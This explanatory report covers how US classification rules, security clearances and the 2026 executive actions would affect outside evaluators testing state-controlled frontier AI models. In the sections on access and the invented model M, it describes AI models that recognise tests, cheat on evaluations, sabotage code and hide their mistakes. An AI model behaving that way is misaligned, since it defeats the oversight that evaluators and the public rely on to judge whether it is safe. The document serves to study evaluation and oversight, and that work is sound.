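# Security clearances and outside evaluation of classified AI models

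## Who tests frontier models from outside, and what classification means

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5 are examples from 2026. Developers test these models before release, and so do outside organisations. The outside evaluators look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, and for behaviour the developer did not intend. They publish much of what they find.

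A government classifies information by having an official formally mark it as harmful to national security if disclosed. Only people the government has approved may then see it. Approval starts with a security clearance, an official finding that a person is eligible for classified information up to a given level.

Outside evaluators began by testing commercial products, which rarely required a security clearance. If a government took control of a frontier model and classified it, evaluators would need the government's permission both to test the model and to publish the results. This issue is most pressing in the United States because most frontier developers are American.

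### The evaluators

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures how much substantial work a model can do by itself. Some of its testing needs no special permission. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reported in November on abilities that could speed up AI research, used public models. METR can reach unreleased models only through the developer. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, but it does not pay for all the computing power it uses on their products. METR has disclosed that this benefit and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Its deepest access is at Anthropic, where since October six METR employees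 have had hardware, office space and internal tools much like those of the company's own risk staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

Apollo Research, which began in London in 2023 with philanthropic grants, specialises in studying scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo.

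The UK AI Security Institute is a taxpayer-funded government body. It assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI. The institute tests whether models can help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, whether they can act for long stretches without a human, and whether their safeguards hold. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written by the institute's staff, describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a written report. A worrying result leads to one or two weeks of manual probing, and a very worrying one leads to several weeks of work by specialists, sometimes including experiments on how much a model helps human volunteers.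 But the institute considered the science too young for anyone to certify a model as safe.

Its American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department. The government recently renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In May 2026, CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers frequently give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one, so an evaluator who sees only the refusal learns about the safeguard but little about the model's ability.

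State control would change CAISI's position more than anyone else's. CAISI is now outside the companies whose models it tests. If the US government controlled a model, CAISI's tests would become a form of self-inspection, because CAISI is part of the same government. The British institute would still be an outsider, though a foreign one.

University groups are the most loosely organised of the evaluators. They are funded mostly by research grants, and much of their work uses commercially available products or open models, whose weights (the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves) anyone may download. Access to unreleased models varies widely, and Hurel and colleagues cite research finding that some large developers gave third parties almost none. Academics have nonetheless written much of the theory about what evaluators should be allowed to see.

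### Black-box and white-box access

A tester with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the tester examine the model's weights or its internal activity. Hurel and colleagues use a stricter definition of white-box access, which requires access to the weights, the architecture, the training data, and the developer's own design documents and test findings. They also define an intermediate level, grey-box access, in which the tester gets some extra information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word, or may retrain the model on a small set of examples.

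Suppose an evaluator gives a model a thousand chances to sabotage a piece of software and the model never takes one. The model may have no tendency towards sabotage, or it may have recognized the test and would behave differently in real use. The evaluator can't tell which from the outputs alone, because they would be the same in both cases. A black-box tester can make the scenario more realistic and try again, but has no sure way to find out whether the model still recognized it as a test.

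A white-box tester can record a model's activations, the internal signals it produces as it works, during obvious tests and during ordinary use. The tester looks for a pattern that marks the difference, weakens that pattern and runs the thousand trials again. If sabotage now appears, that is evidence that the clean record depended partly on the model recognising the test. It isn't proof, because the pattern might also represent something else. But it bears directly on the cause of the behaviour, which black-box testers can guess wrongly. Stephen Casper and colleagues stressed this weakness in a 2024 paper that Hurel and colleagues cite.

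The example is plausible. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says in the Axios article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that models increasingly cheat on evaluations and learn to tell when they are being evaluated. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching.

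Deeper access also increases the security risk. Developers guard model weights closely because anyone who can copy them can steal the model. METR's employee-level access at Anthropic leaves out details of model architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), so it falls short of full white-box access as Hurel and colleagues define it. A government that had classified a model for fear of theft would presumably be at least as careful. A secretive owner therefore has most reason to refuse the access that evaluators most need to answer the hard questions.

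### Access by permission

Outside evaluators have a right to almost none of this access. In the United States, companies choose whether to let outsiders test unreleased models, so, as Chan told Axios, "you have to stay on their good side." Europe goes a little further. Signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access", but nobody has settled what counts as sufficient. According to NPR, the EU's AI Act recommends using third-party evaluators but does not require it.

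Developers can therefore shrink access without breaking any law. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks, and that several groups often share one connection with a cap on its use. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, reported that OpenAI agreed to give it five business days with Astra before the public release but gave it only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Four days would be enough for little more than running the automated tests in the British institute's first tier, not counting the time for checking and reporting.

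Contracts also govern what evaluators may say. Anthropic places evaluators in three tiers. Those on the lowest, such as SecureBio, need the company's approval before they publish. METR, on the highest, can publish without approval, though Infobae reports that Anthropic can still require it to redact information in certain narrow categories. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information about the company's safety work would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and that the company wants evaluators to examine such material and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

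In November, for example, METR concluded from internal data and staff interviews that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He explained that the material was commercially sensitive and that it might show others how to speed up their own development. A government could give the second reason, almost word for word, for classifying the same material.

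In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges that the company's November agreements fall short of that pledge, though he welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything. If he is right, an evaluator who counted on the pledge can complain but has no way to enforce it.

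Evaluators have no secure right of access for classification to take away. Companies now decide who can test their models, and under classification the government would decide instead. That would still be a large change. Companies have a reason to allow testing, because an outside report helps customers and regulators trust their models. The penalties also differ. An evaluator who breaks a confidentiality agreement risks a lawsuit and the loss of future access, while someone who discloses classified information without permission can go to prison.

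### Levels of classification and conditions for access

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the basic US rules for classifying information. It defines three levels by the harm an official could reasonably expect from disclosure: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage.

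A person may see classified information only on three conditions:

- **Eligibility.** A government agency has looked into the person's background and found them eligible for information at that level. This is the security clearance. A clearance for Secret does not cover Top Secret.
- **A signed nondisclosure agreement.** The person accepts, in a contract with the government, a duty not to reveal classified information to anyone who lacks permission to have it.
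- **Need-to-know.** Whoever holds the information decides that this person requires it for an authorised task.

For an evaluator, need-to-know may well be a harder condition to meet than the clearance itself. A Top Secret clearance would not by itself entitle a METR researcher to see a classified model. Someone in charge of the model would first have to decide that her test served an authorised government purpose, and her belief that the public should know the result would not count towards that decision.

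### Degrees of state control

A government can control a model without owning it, and the United States tried several ways in 2026. The mildest was voluntary testing. By May all five major American frontier developers had testing agreements with CAISI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, although Congress had given the centre no permanent legal standing. Within a week the Commerce Department had removed its announcement of the newest agreements from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. Executive Order 14409, issued in June, set out a voluntary framework under which developers offer the government certain models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them.

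The US government also began to influence who could use a model. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used its export-control powers and gave the company 90 minutes to comply, and that Anthropic then switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. Two weeks later OpenAI put off the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It released the model to a small group of vetted partners and shared their details with the authorities, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve or reject releases and that all such cooperation is voluntary, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. That description may fit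 the GPT-5.6 launch, but it is hard to reconcile with the order to Anthropic.

Contracts also give a government leverage over developers. As a buyer, it can set terms of use, and in 2026 the administration proposed terms that would let it use the AI it buys for any lawful government purpose. When Anthropic insisted on limits, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the two sides went to court. A government can also commission its own model. The developer might then keep selling a commercial model that outsiders can test, while they have no access to a related model built under the contract.

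Equity stakes may change less than government orders do, though they sound more drastic. In 2025 the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel and took no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 October that President Trump answered "I might" when TIME asked him about similar holdings in the two AI companies. A minority shareholder without a board seat has no power to choose a model's testers. The June order to Anthropic involved no shares, yet it left the model with no users within hours.

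Full ownership, or nationalisation, would give the government the model, its weights and its test records. Trump flatly ruled it out in the same interview, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*.

As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that any government has classified or nationalised a commercial frontier model, though a government that had built a model in secret would not necessarily have announced it. But the process of selecting and testing these models has become secret. The June order uses a classified benchmark of cyber capability to determine which models it covers, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). The government had still not released the resulting framework by mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out that outsiders could not tell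 which models it covered. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, and officials have told the centre to stop publishing its assessments, which it has done, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

### The gates

An evaluator who wanted to go on testing a model after a government had classified it, and to go on publishing, would face six gates, in roughly this order:

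1. **The decision to classify.** An official decides what is secret: the weights, the test results, the methods of testing, or all of them.
2. **Clearance.** Each evaluator needs a security clearance, and the organisation needs a facility clearance, the equivalent finding for an employer that wants to do classified contract work.
3. **Need-to-know.** The model's custodian decides whether the test serves an authorised task. The model may also sit in a special access program, which keeps its own list of admitted people.
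4. **Nationality.** Foreign citizens, and organisations with foreign owners or funders, meet extra restrictions.
5. **The secure facility.** The testing takes place in an accredited room or building, on the government's computers and under its rules on what may come in or go out.
6. **Publication.** Government reviewers read the evaluator's report before anyone else does, and can require cuts.

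## How a frontier model or its test results could become classified

The main US rules let officials classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. Most frontier models are private property, so an official can't classify one just because he or she thinks it is dangerous. Two older statutes, on nuclear secrets and on patents, also apply to privately held information, but only in narrow fields. Test results are easier to classify than models because government testers produce many of them.

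The main classification rules are in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which was still in force in late 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees classification, issued new appeal procedures under the order on 17 August 2026. ISOO's list of notices up to 4 November includes none about a replacement.

### The four conditions

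An official may classify information under the order only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The official has original classification authority, the power to declare something secret for the first time. The president, the vice president and certain agency heads have it, and they can delegate it in writing.
2. The government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
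3. The information falls into one of eight listed categories.
4. Unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and the official can identify or describe the damage.

A frontier model could easily fit the categories of information that can be classified. One covers scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security. Others cover the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure, and the development of weapons of mass destruction. If a model can break into a bank's network, the potential damage is also easy to describe.

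The condition on government ownership, production or control protects a private model from classification. Suppose a company trains a model with its own money on its own servers. Even if an official is certain that publishing the weights would do exceptionally grave damage, this order gives the official no power to classify them. Nor can the official use the order to classify a report by an outside evaluator who tests the company's product independently.

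State control changes this, but how much depends on the kind of control. If the government nationalised a developer, it would own the weights, the training records and the internal test reports, and could classify them all. If it commissioned a model, the developer would be producing it for the government. A minority shareholding would have neither effect, because shareholders don't own a company's information.

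The government would have a weaker legal basis for classifying a model if it only controlled access to the model than if it had bought or commissioned it. The order defines "control" as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic who could use its models, but no agency had originated those models.

The order can also treat a model and its test results differently. When a company lends the government a model for testing, the company still owns the weights. But government testers produce the notes and scores, so an official can classify them. An official can also classify the report of an outside evaluator whom the government hires, because she produces it for the government.

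Classification rules may apply to university groups even when nobody has hired them to test a model. Under the order, a federal contractor or grantee who produces information they believe needs classifying must protect it and promptly send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. A professor who used a federal grant to show that a model could design a new weapon might have to wait for that decision before publishing.

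The rules are less clear for a model that an agency has retrained on classified documents. In a March 2026 notice, ISOO told agencies that Executive Order 13526 governs classified information on AI systems, and that staff must not enter such information into systems not accredited for it. The notice does not address whether the retrained model's weights themselves become classified. Models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, so an agency would have good reason to assume that the weights are classified. An outside evaluator could then test the original commercial model but not the version the agency relied on.

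### What the order forbids

The order bars officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. These bans would matter to evaluators, whose work often involves finding other people's mistakes.

But the bans depend on the official's purpose, which outsiders can rarely see. Suppose an agency's testers miss a model's tendency to sabotage code, and an outside evaluator finds it after the agency has deployed the model. Officials cannot legally classify her finding to hide the testers' mistake, but they may classify it because a foreign intelligence service could use it to provoke the same sabotage. The published report would be missing the same lines whichever reason they had.

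The order also bars the classification of "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". A paper on why neural networks learn to recognise tests would have a fair claim to this protection, but a measurement of how well a state-controlled model can hack power stations would have almost none. Most evaluation is closer to the second case, because evaluators choose which abilities to test based on the harm those abilities could do.

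Someone who lawfully holds classified information can challenge its classification status before an impartial official or panel, then appeal to an interagency panel. The order forbids retaliation for such challenges. An evaluator without a clearance can't use this procedure. Under the order, officials should not classify information when they have significant doubt about the need, but this rule creates no rights that a court could enforce.

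An agency can also classify a test report after someone requests it under the Freedom of Information Act, provided that the agency has never officially released the report. A senior official must take part in the decision and consider each document separately. A request for CAISI's unpublished assessments could therefore prompt the government to classify them.

If the official can't set an earlier date, classification normally lasts 10 years, and it can last up to 25. Ten years may be reasonable for a submarine design, but developers replace frontier models within a year or two. A test result would usually come out too late to help anyone decide whether to trust the model.

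### Nuclear data and secret inventions

Executive Order 13526 requires an official to decide that something is secret, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes a category of information called Restricted Data secret from its creation, unless the government has removed the information from that category. Restricted Data covers information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition makes no exception for information that a private citizen produces.

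Suppose an evaluator who has never dealt with the government asks a commercial model to design a nuclear warhead, to see whether it can, and it produces a workable design. The government could argue that her transcript contained Restricted Data from the moment the model wrote it, even though the model was privately owned and she had no clearance.

The courts have never settled how broadly this principle applies. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the author said he had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

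Restricted Data does not cover AI research in general. Congress could pass a similar law for AI. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) treat the Atomic Energy Act as a reasonable precedent. They support restrictions on dangerous AI but expect such a law to face First Amendment challenges. A court would probably treat a ban on publishing AI research as a classic prior restraint, which is presumptively unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

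Mark and Scher think weights have weaker protection than research, because the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They draw on a 1990s case about encryption software, in which an appeals court distinguished between code that communicates with people and code that only instructs a machine, though the case did not become binding precedent. If they are right, Congress could more easily keep a private model's weights secret than stop an independent evaluator from describing what the model does. The evaluator might then still be free to publish about the model after losing the ability to test it.

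Patent law gives the government a smaller power over private inventions. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows certain applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the patent office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. The inventor can claim compensation.

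These orders would rarely affect evaluation, because developers usually keep weights as trade secrets rather than patenting them, and an evaluator's report is not a patent application. But a secrecy order could cover a new training method or a new way of reading a model's internal activity if its inventor had applied for a patent.

### Four things that can be secret separately

The phrase "classified model" can describe several situations, and outside evaluators could do very different amounts of work in each.

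| What is secret | How it could happen | What an uncleared evaluator could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The government owns or commissioned the model and classifies it | Test related models, if the developer sells any |
| The deployment | An agency runs a commercial model on a classified network | Test the commercial version |
| The test | The government keeps its tasks and pass marks secret | Test the same model with other tasks |
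| The result | An official classifies a score or finding | Run separate tests and publish those results |

A commercial model can be used for classified work without becoming classified itself. OpenAI has a contract to provide AI services on the Defense Department's classified systems, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, has used Anthropic's Mythos 5. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the agency lost that access in June. The NSA's use of Mythos 5 did not make the model classified, but the agency's prompts, the model's answers and which systems the model could reach might all have been classified.

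The agency could learn something about the version on its own network from an outside test of the commercial version, but some results might not apply because the agency might have removed safeguards, connected the model to other software or retrained it. If METR found that the commercial version cheated on long programming tasks, the agency would have good reason to check its own copy for the same behavior. A finding that the model refused to write malware might not apply if the agency had altered its copy to prevent such refusals.

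Deployments of this kind are likely to spread. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* reports that the Energy Department's national laboratories were the first to host frontier models in classified settings. It also reports that the NSA and US Cyber Command have begun studying how to run leading commercial models safely on the most highly classified systems.

### Executive Order 14409

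The clearest case of a secret test for commercial models comes from the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. Much of the order deals with defence against hackers, such as securing agencies' networks and setting up a clearinghouse where companies and the government can coordinate the search for software flaws. A separate section on frontier models gave agencies 60 days to complete two tasks.

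One was to build a classified benchmarking process that measures how well a model can carry out cyber operations, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency share this work. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so outside evaluators might see the assessments but have no right to them.

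The other task was to design a voluntary framework with AI companies. Under the order, a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model it is developing counts as a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners", under conditions that include confidentiality and nondisclosure;
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access.

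An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

Designation as a covered frontier model does not make a model classified, and the company could still sell it to anyone. Designation also depends only on cyber ability, so a model that was good at biology, or that schemed against its users, would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define "covered frontier model".

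The order does not mention independent evaluators, so it is unclear whether they count as trusted partners. If they do, a developer in the programme might have to wait until the government's 30 days were over before letting METR or Apollo test its model; otherwise, it could let them test at the same time as the government. The answer may be in the unpublished framework.

Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* reports that the framework leaves out open models. Outsiders could still download and test those models. The article also says that five Democratic senators asked the administration in a letter of 3 August whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. They wanted an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026)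 reports that a senior NSA official said later that month that the agency wanted access to "all" models. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies had joined.

### What NSPM-11 adds

On 5 June, three days after the executive order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on the government's own use of AI. It orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced commercial models quickly and from several suppliers. It also lets them customise these models or build their own when security or the mission requires it. Customised and government-built models are the most likely to be fully classified, because the government would have produced or commissioned them.

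The memorandum gave the NSA's director and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI "at appropriate classification levels", for White House review before publication "where appropriate", so some methods could be public and others secret. It also calls for a classified annex, a test range for national security uses of AI, and partnerships with willing companies that may include joint red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It tells officials to begin setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government whom agencies could call on.

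Another provision could limit the effect of an evaluator's finding. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system the military depends on unless the government knows and approves. The aim is to stop a supplier from switching off a tool in wartime. But if an outside evaluator found that a commercial model hides its own mistakes, the developer could correct the public version at once, while the military's copy might keep the fault until officials approved the change.

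The two directives also shift testing towards the intelligence agencies. Horizon notes that the memorandum does not mention the Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs, and that the executive order only gives CAISI's parent agency a right to be consulted. OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations. CAISI at least started out publishing its work, whereas the NSA's work is ordinarily secret, so its staff would have to make an exception to publish anything.

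### Whether the framework is voluntary

Executive Order 14409 states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, an article by lawyers in the National Law Review, calls this an explicit prohibition on mandatory licensing.

That reading goes too far because the clause limits only what the section itself authorises. Elsewhere, the order leaves all existing agency powers untouched, so the Commerce Department could use its export-control powers against Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order's text.

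Critics on both the left and the right think that developers no longer have a real choice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order created an involuntary approval system in practice, citing the Anthropic episode and the limited launch of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report that the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch on 8 July. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want such a process to become the "long-term default".

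Keeping the benchmark secret adds to the pressure on developers. hightechir's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* points out that a developer can't measure its model against a threshold it doesn't know, so it has to ask the government whether the model is covered. The government also helps choose who gets early access, which gives companies a commercial reason to take part. Campus Technology adds that the government could exert pressure through contracts and research funding.

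The critics' account of how the system worked in the summer of 2026 is more convincing. No law required OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, but the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Still, two episodes in one month are weak evidence of a lasting system. A developer with no government contracts might also find it easier to refuse.

The dispute matters to evaluators because a developer in a voluntary programme can refuse any terms that would shut out independent testers or stop it from sharing results with them. If refusal carries a penalty, the government can in effect set those terms for a model it has neither bought nor classified.

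### How a secret test produces a secret result

Once an official has classified information, anyone who reproduces, extracts or summarises it must carry its markings into the new document, even if they have no classification authority themselves. This is called derivative classification. An evaluator who described a secret task in her report would have to mark the description at the same level as the task.

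A score is a less obvious case, because saying that a model completed 14 of 20 tasks reveals nothing about what the tasks were. Whether the score is classified depends on the agency's classification guide, which lists kinds of information and the level for each. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Executive Order* called these guides the "detailed operating instructions" of the system and reported that more than 2,000 were in use when President Obama signed his executive order on classification.

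The government has sound reasons to keep some cyber tests secret. Detailed tasks could show attackers which methods work, and an adversary could learn which attacks the government can detect. Outside evaluators also keep some tasks private so that developers can't train their models on them.

There is less reason to hide a test's results than the test itself, though a result can sometimes reveal part of the test. Suppose one model solves 40% of a public set of hacking tasks and the government does not designate it, while a similar model solves 45% and the government does. Anyone who knew the scores and both decisions could guess roughly where the secret threshold lay.

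Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, expects participating companies to learn their own scores while the public learns nothing. She adds that even a model's developers may not be told its score if they lack clearance. Tech Policy Press's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes a compromise in which the tests stay classified but the government publishes a computing or capability threshold, so developers know whether it will review their models.

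An invented example shows how a guide would work on an evaluator's report. Two cleared evaluators test a state-controlled model, here called M, under contract to the agency that runs it. The agency's guide has four rules:

- The existence of the testing programme, its dates and its size are unclassified.
- Descriptions of benchmark tasks are Secret.
- Any measurement of M's cyber ability is Secret.
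- Unpatched flaws in American infrastructure are Top Secret.

| Line in the report | Marking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Two evaluators tested M for 15 working days. | Unclassified | It gives only the size of the programme. |
| 2. They set M 60 hacking tasks, of which 20 came from the secret benchmark. | Unclassified | The numbers reveal nothing about the tasks. |
| 3. One benchmark task was to take over a copy of a named water-treatment system. | Secret | It describes a task. |
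| 4. M completed 14 of the 20 benchmark tasks. | Secret | It measures cyber ability. |
| 5. M completed 31 of the 40 public tasks. | Secret | It measures cyber ability, even though the tasks are public. |
| 6. M found an unpatched flaw in software that American power companies use. | Top Secret | It concerns a flaw in infrastructure. |
| 7. M sabotaged code more often when it showed no sign of recognising a test. | Undecided | The guide has no rule for this. |
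| 8. The agency refused to let the evaluators record M's activations. | Unclassified | Embarrassment is not a ground for secrecy. |
| 9. The agency's own testers missed the sabotage because they set up their test wrongly. | Undecided | Error is not a ground for secrecy, but the line reveals the sabotage. |

Under these markings, the public could read lines 1, 2 and 8. They would learn that the evaluators had tested M and that the agency had refused one of their requests, but not whether M was dangerous. Almost everyone would agree that line 6 should stay secret until the software's maker has fixed the flaw. Keeping line 5 secret is harder to defend, because the tasks are already public and the result exposes no secret method. An official could reply that a rival state could use an exact score to judge how capable M is.

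Line 7 matters most to anyone deciding whether to trust the model, and the guide doesn't settle whether it is classified. As contractors, the evaluators would have to protect the finding if they believed it needed classifying, and the agency would have 30 days to decide. An official could classify it as a vulnerability of a government system. The evaluators could answer that researchers already know models sometimes behave differently under test, but that is a better argument for publishing a general warning than for publishing how often M sabotages code.

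Lines that are harmless separately can also become classified when combined. Suppose the report gives the date the evaluators delivered their hacking results, and the agency has announced that it suspended M the next day. Neither date is secret, but a reader who saw both would suspect that M had done something alarming. The order lets an official classify such a combination if it reveals something damaging that the separate items don't. ISOO's *Classified National Security Information (CNSI) Guidance* lists a notice on when a combination needs its own classification decision. So an evaluator could follow every rule in the guide and still not know which sentences she could publish.

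A different guide could allow much more to be released without revealing any tasks. It could permit exact scores on public tests and replace line 4 with a statement that M had passed a published threshold. The order would support this approach, since it requires agencies to mark which portions of a document are classified and, where practicable, to put a small amount of secret material in a separate addendum so that the rest can circulate. But the official who approves the guide may also run the programme, and so may be responsible for the model that the evaluators have criticised.

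## Getting people and organisations cleared

The two evaluators who tested the invented model M already had security clearances. A METR researcher couldn't apply for one, because nobody in the United States can request their own clearance. A government agency, or a contractor with a facility clearance, must sponsor the person and certify that they need classified information for a particular job.

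Contractors' staff wait about eight months on average for a Top Secret clearance, while developers release new frontier models every few weeks. An evaluator who applied on the day a government classified a model might get access to it only after developers had replaced it.

### From questionnaire to clearance

Suppose an agency hires an American nonprofit to test a classified model, and one of the nonprofit's researchers needs a Top Secret clearance. The nonprofit's facility security officer, the employee responsible for protecting its classified work, opens the case. The researcher fills in a long questionnaire about her past, including ten years of homes and jobs, her foreign contacts, her debts, and any arrests or drug use. Incomplete submissions cause delays. Reviewers rejected 2.9% of cases between April and June 2026, and the rejected cases took an average of 12.5 days to sort out,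 according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, usually carries out the investigation. It is responsible for 85% of the federal government's clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025). For a Secret clearance, investigators rely mostly on records. For Top Secret, they also interview the applicant and people who know her, such as neighbours and former employers. Some agencies add a polygraph test. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, a former CIA official recalls being vetted for about six months.

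An official called an adjudicator then reads the file and decides. The national standard is Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which took effect in 2017. Its 13 guidelines cover matters such as allegiance, foreign influence, money, alcohol, drugs, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information. The adjudicator must weigh the good and the bad in a person's whole record. If doubt remains, the directive requires the adjudicator to resolve it in favour of national security, so an unclear file counts against the applicant.

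AI evaluators may have more to explain than most applicants. Their field is international, and many have relatives, co-authors or former employers abroad. Cannabis use can count against an applicant even where state law allows it. The clearance guidelines also cover breaking into computer systems without permission, so professional testers, who attack systems for a living, would want to keep proof that the owners had agreed. None of these leads to automatic refusal. Adjudicators consider how recent and serious the conduct was. Lying about it on the form can do an applicant more harm than the conduct itself.

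The agency can let the researcher start earlier on an interim clearance, after checking her form, her fingerprints and some records. It can withdraw this clearance whenever the investigation turns up a problem. An interim clearance also gives less access than a full one. An interim Secret clearance does not cover Restricted Data, so its holder couldn't run a test that used real nuclear weapons data.

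Checks continue after someone is cleared. Investigators used to re-examine cleared people every few years, but the Performance Accountability Council reports that DCSA retired these reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. Continuous vetting has replaced them. It automatically searches criminal, financial and other records and sends an alert when something changes. ClearanceJobs, a jobs and news site for people with clearances, reports that the system has roughly 984,000 contractor enrolments.

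An open alert can stop a cleared person from moving to a new contract or a special access program, and the government gives employers no firm date for resolving it. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that a representative of the contractor MANTECH described such delays among cleared employees. Unlike a welder who may spend ten years on the same submarine programme, evaluators could face this problem often, because they might need a new admission for each model they test.

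### Clearing the organisation

The researcher's employer needs a facility clearance under 32 CFR Part 117, the federal rule on how contractors protect classified information. Like an individual, an organisation can't apply on its own. It needs a sponsor, which must be a government agency or a cleared contractor that wants it to do classified work.

The rule requires the organisation to exist under American law, have a record of lawful conduct and disclose foreign ownership and influence, which can lead to further restrictions. Its most senior manager, its security officer and the official responsible for insider threats all need clearances at the same level as the organisation. The chair of the board normally needs one too, but other directors can formally exclude themselves from classified matters instead. Uncleared leaders could therefore delay a nonprofit's application even if every researcher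 on the project had a clearance.

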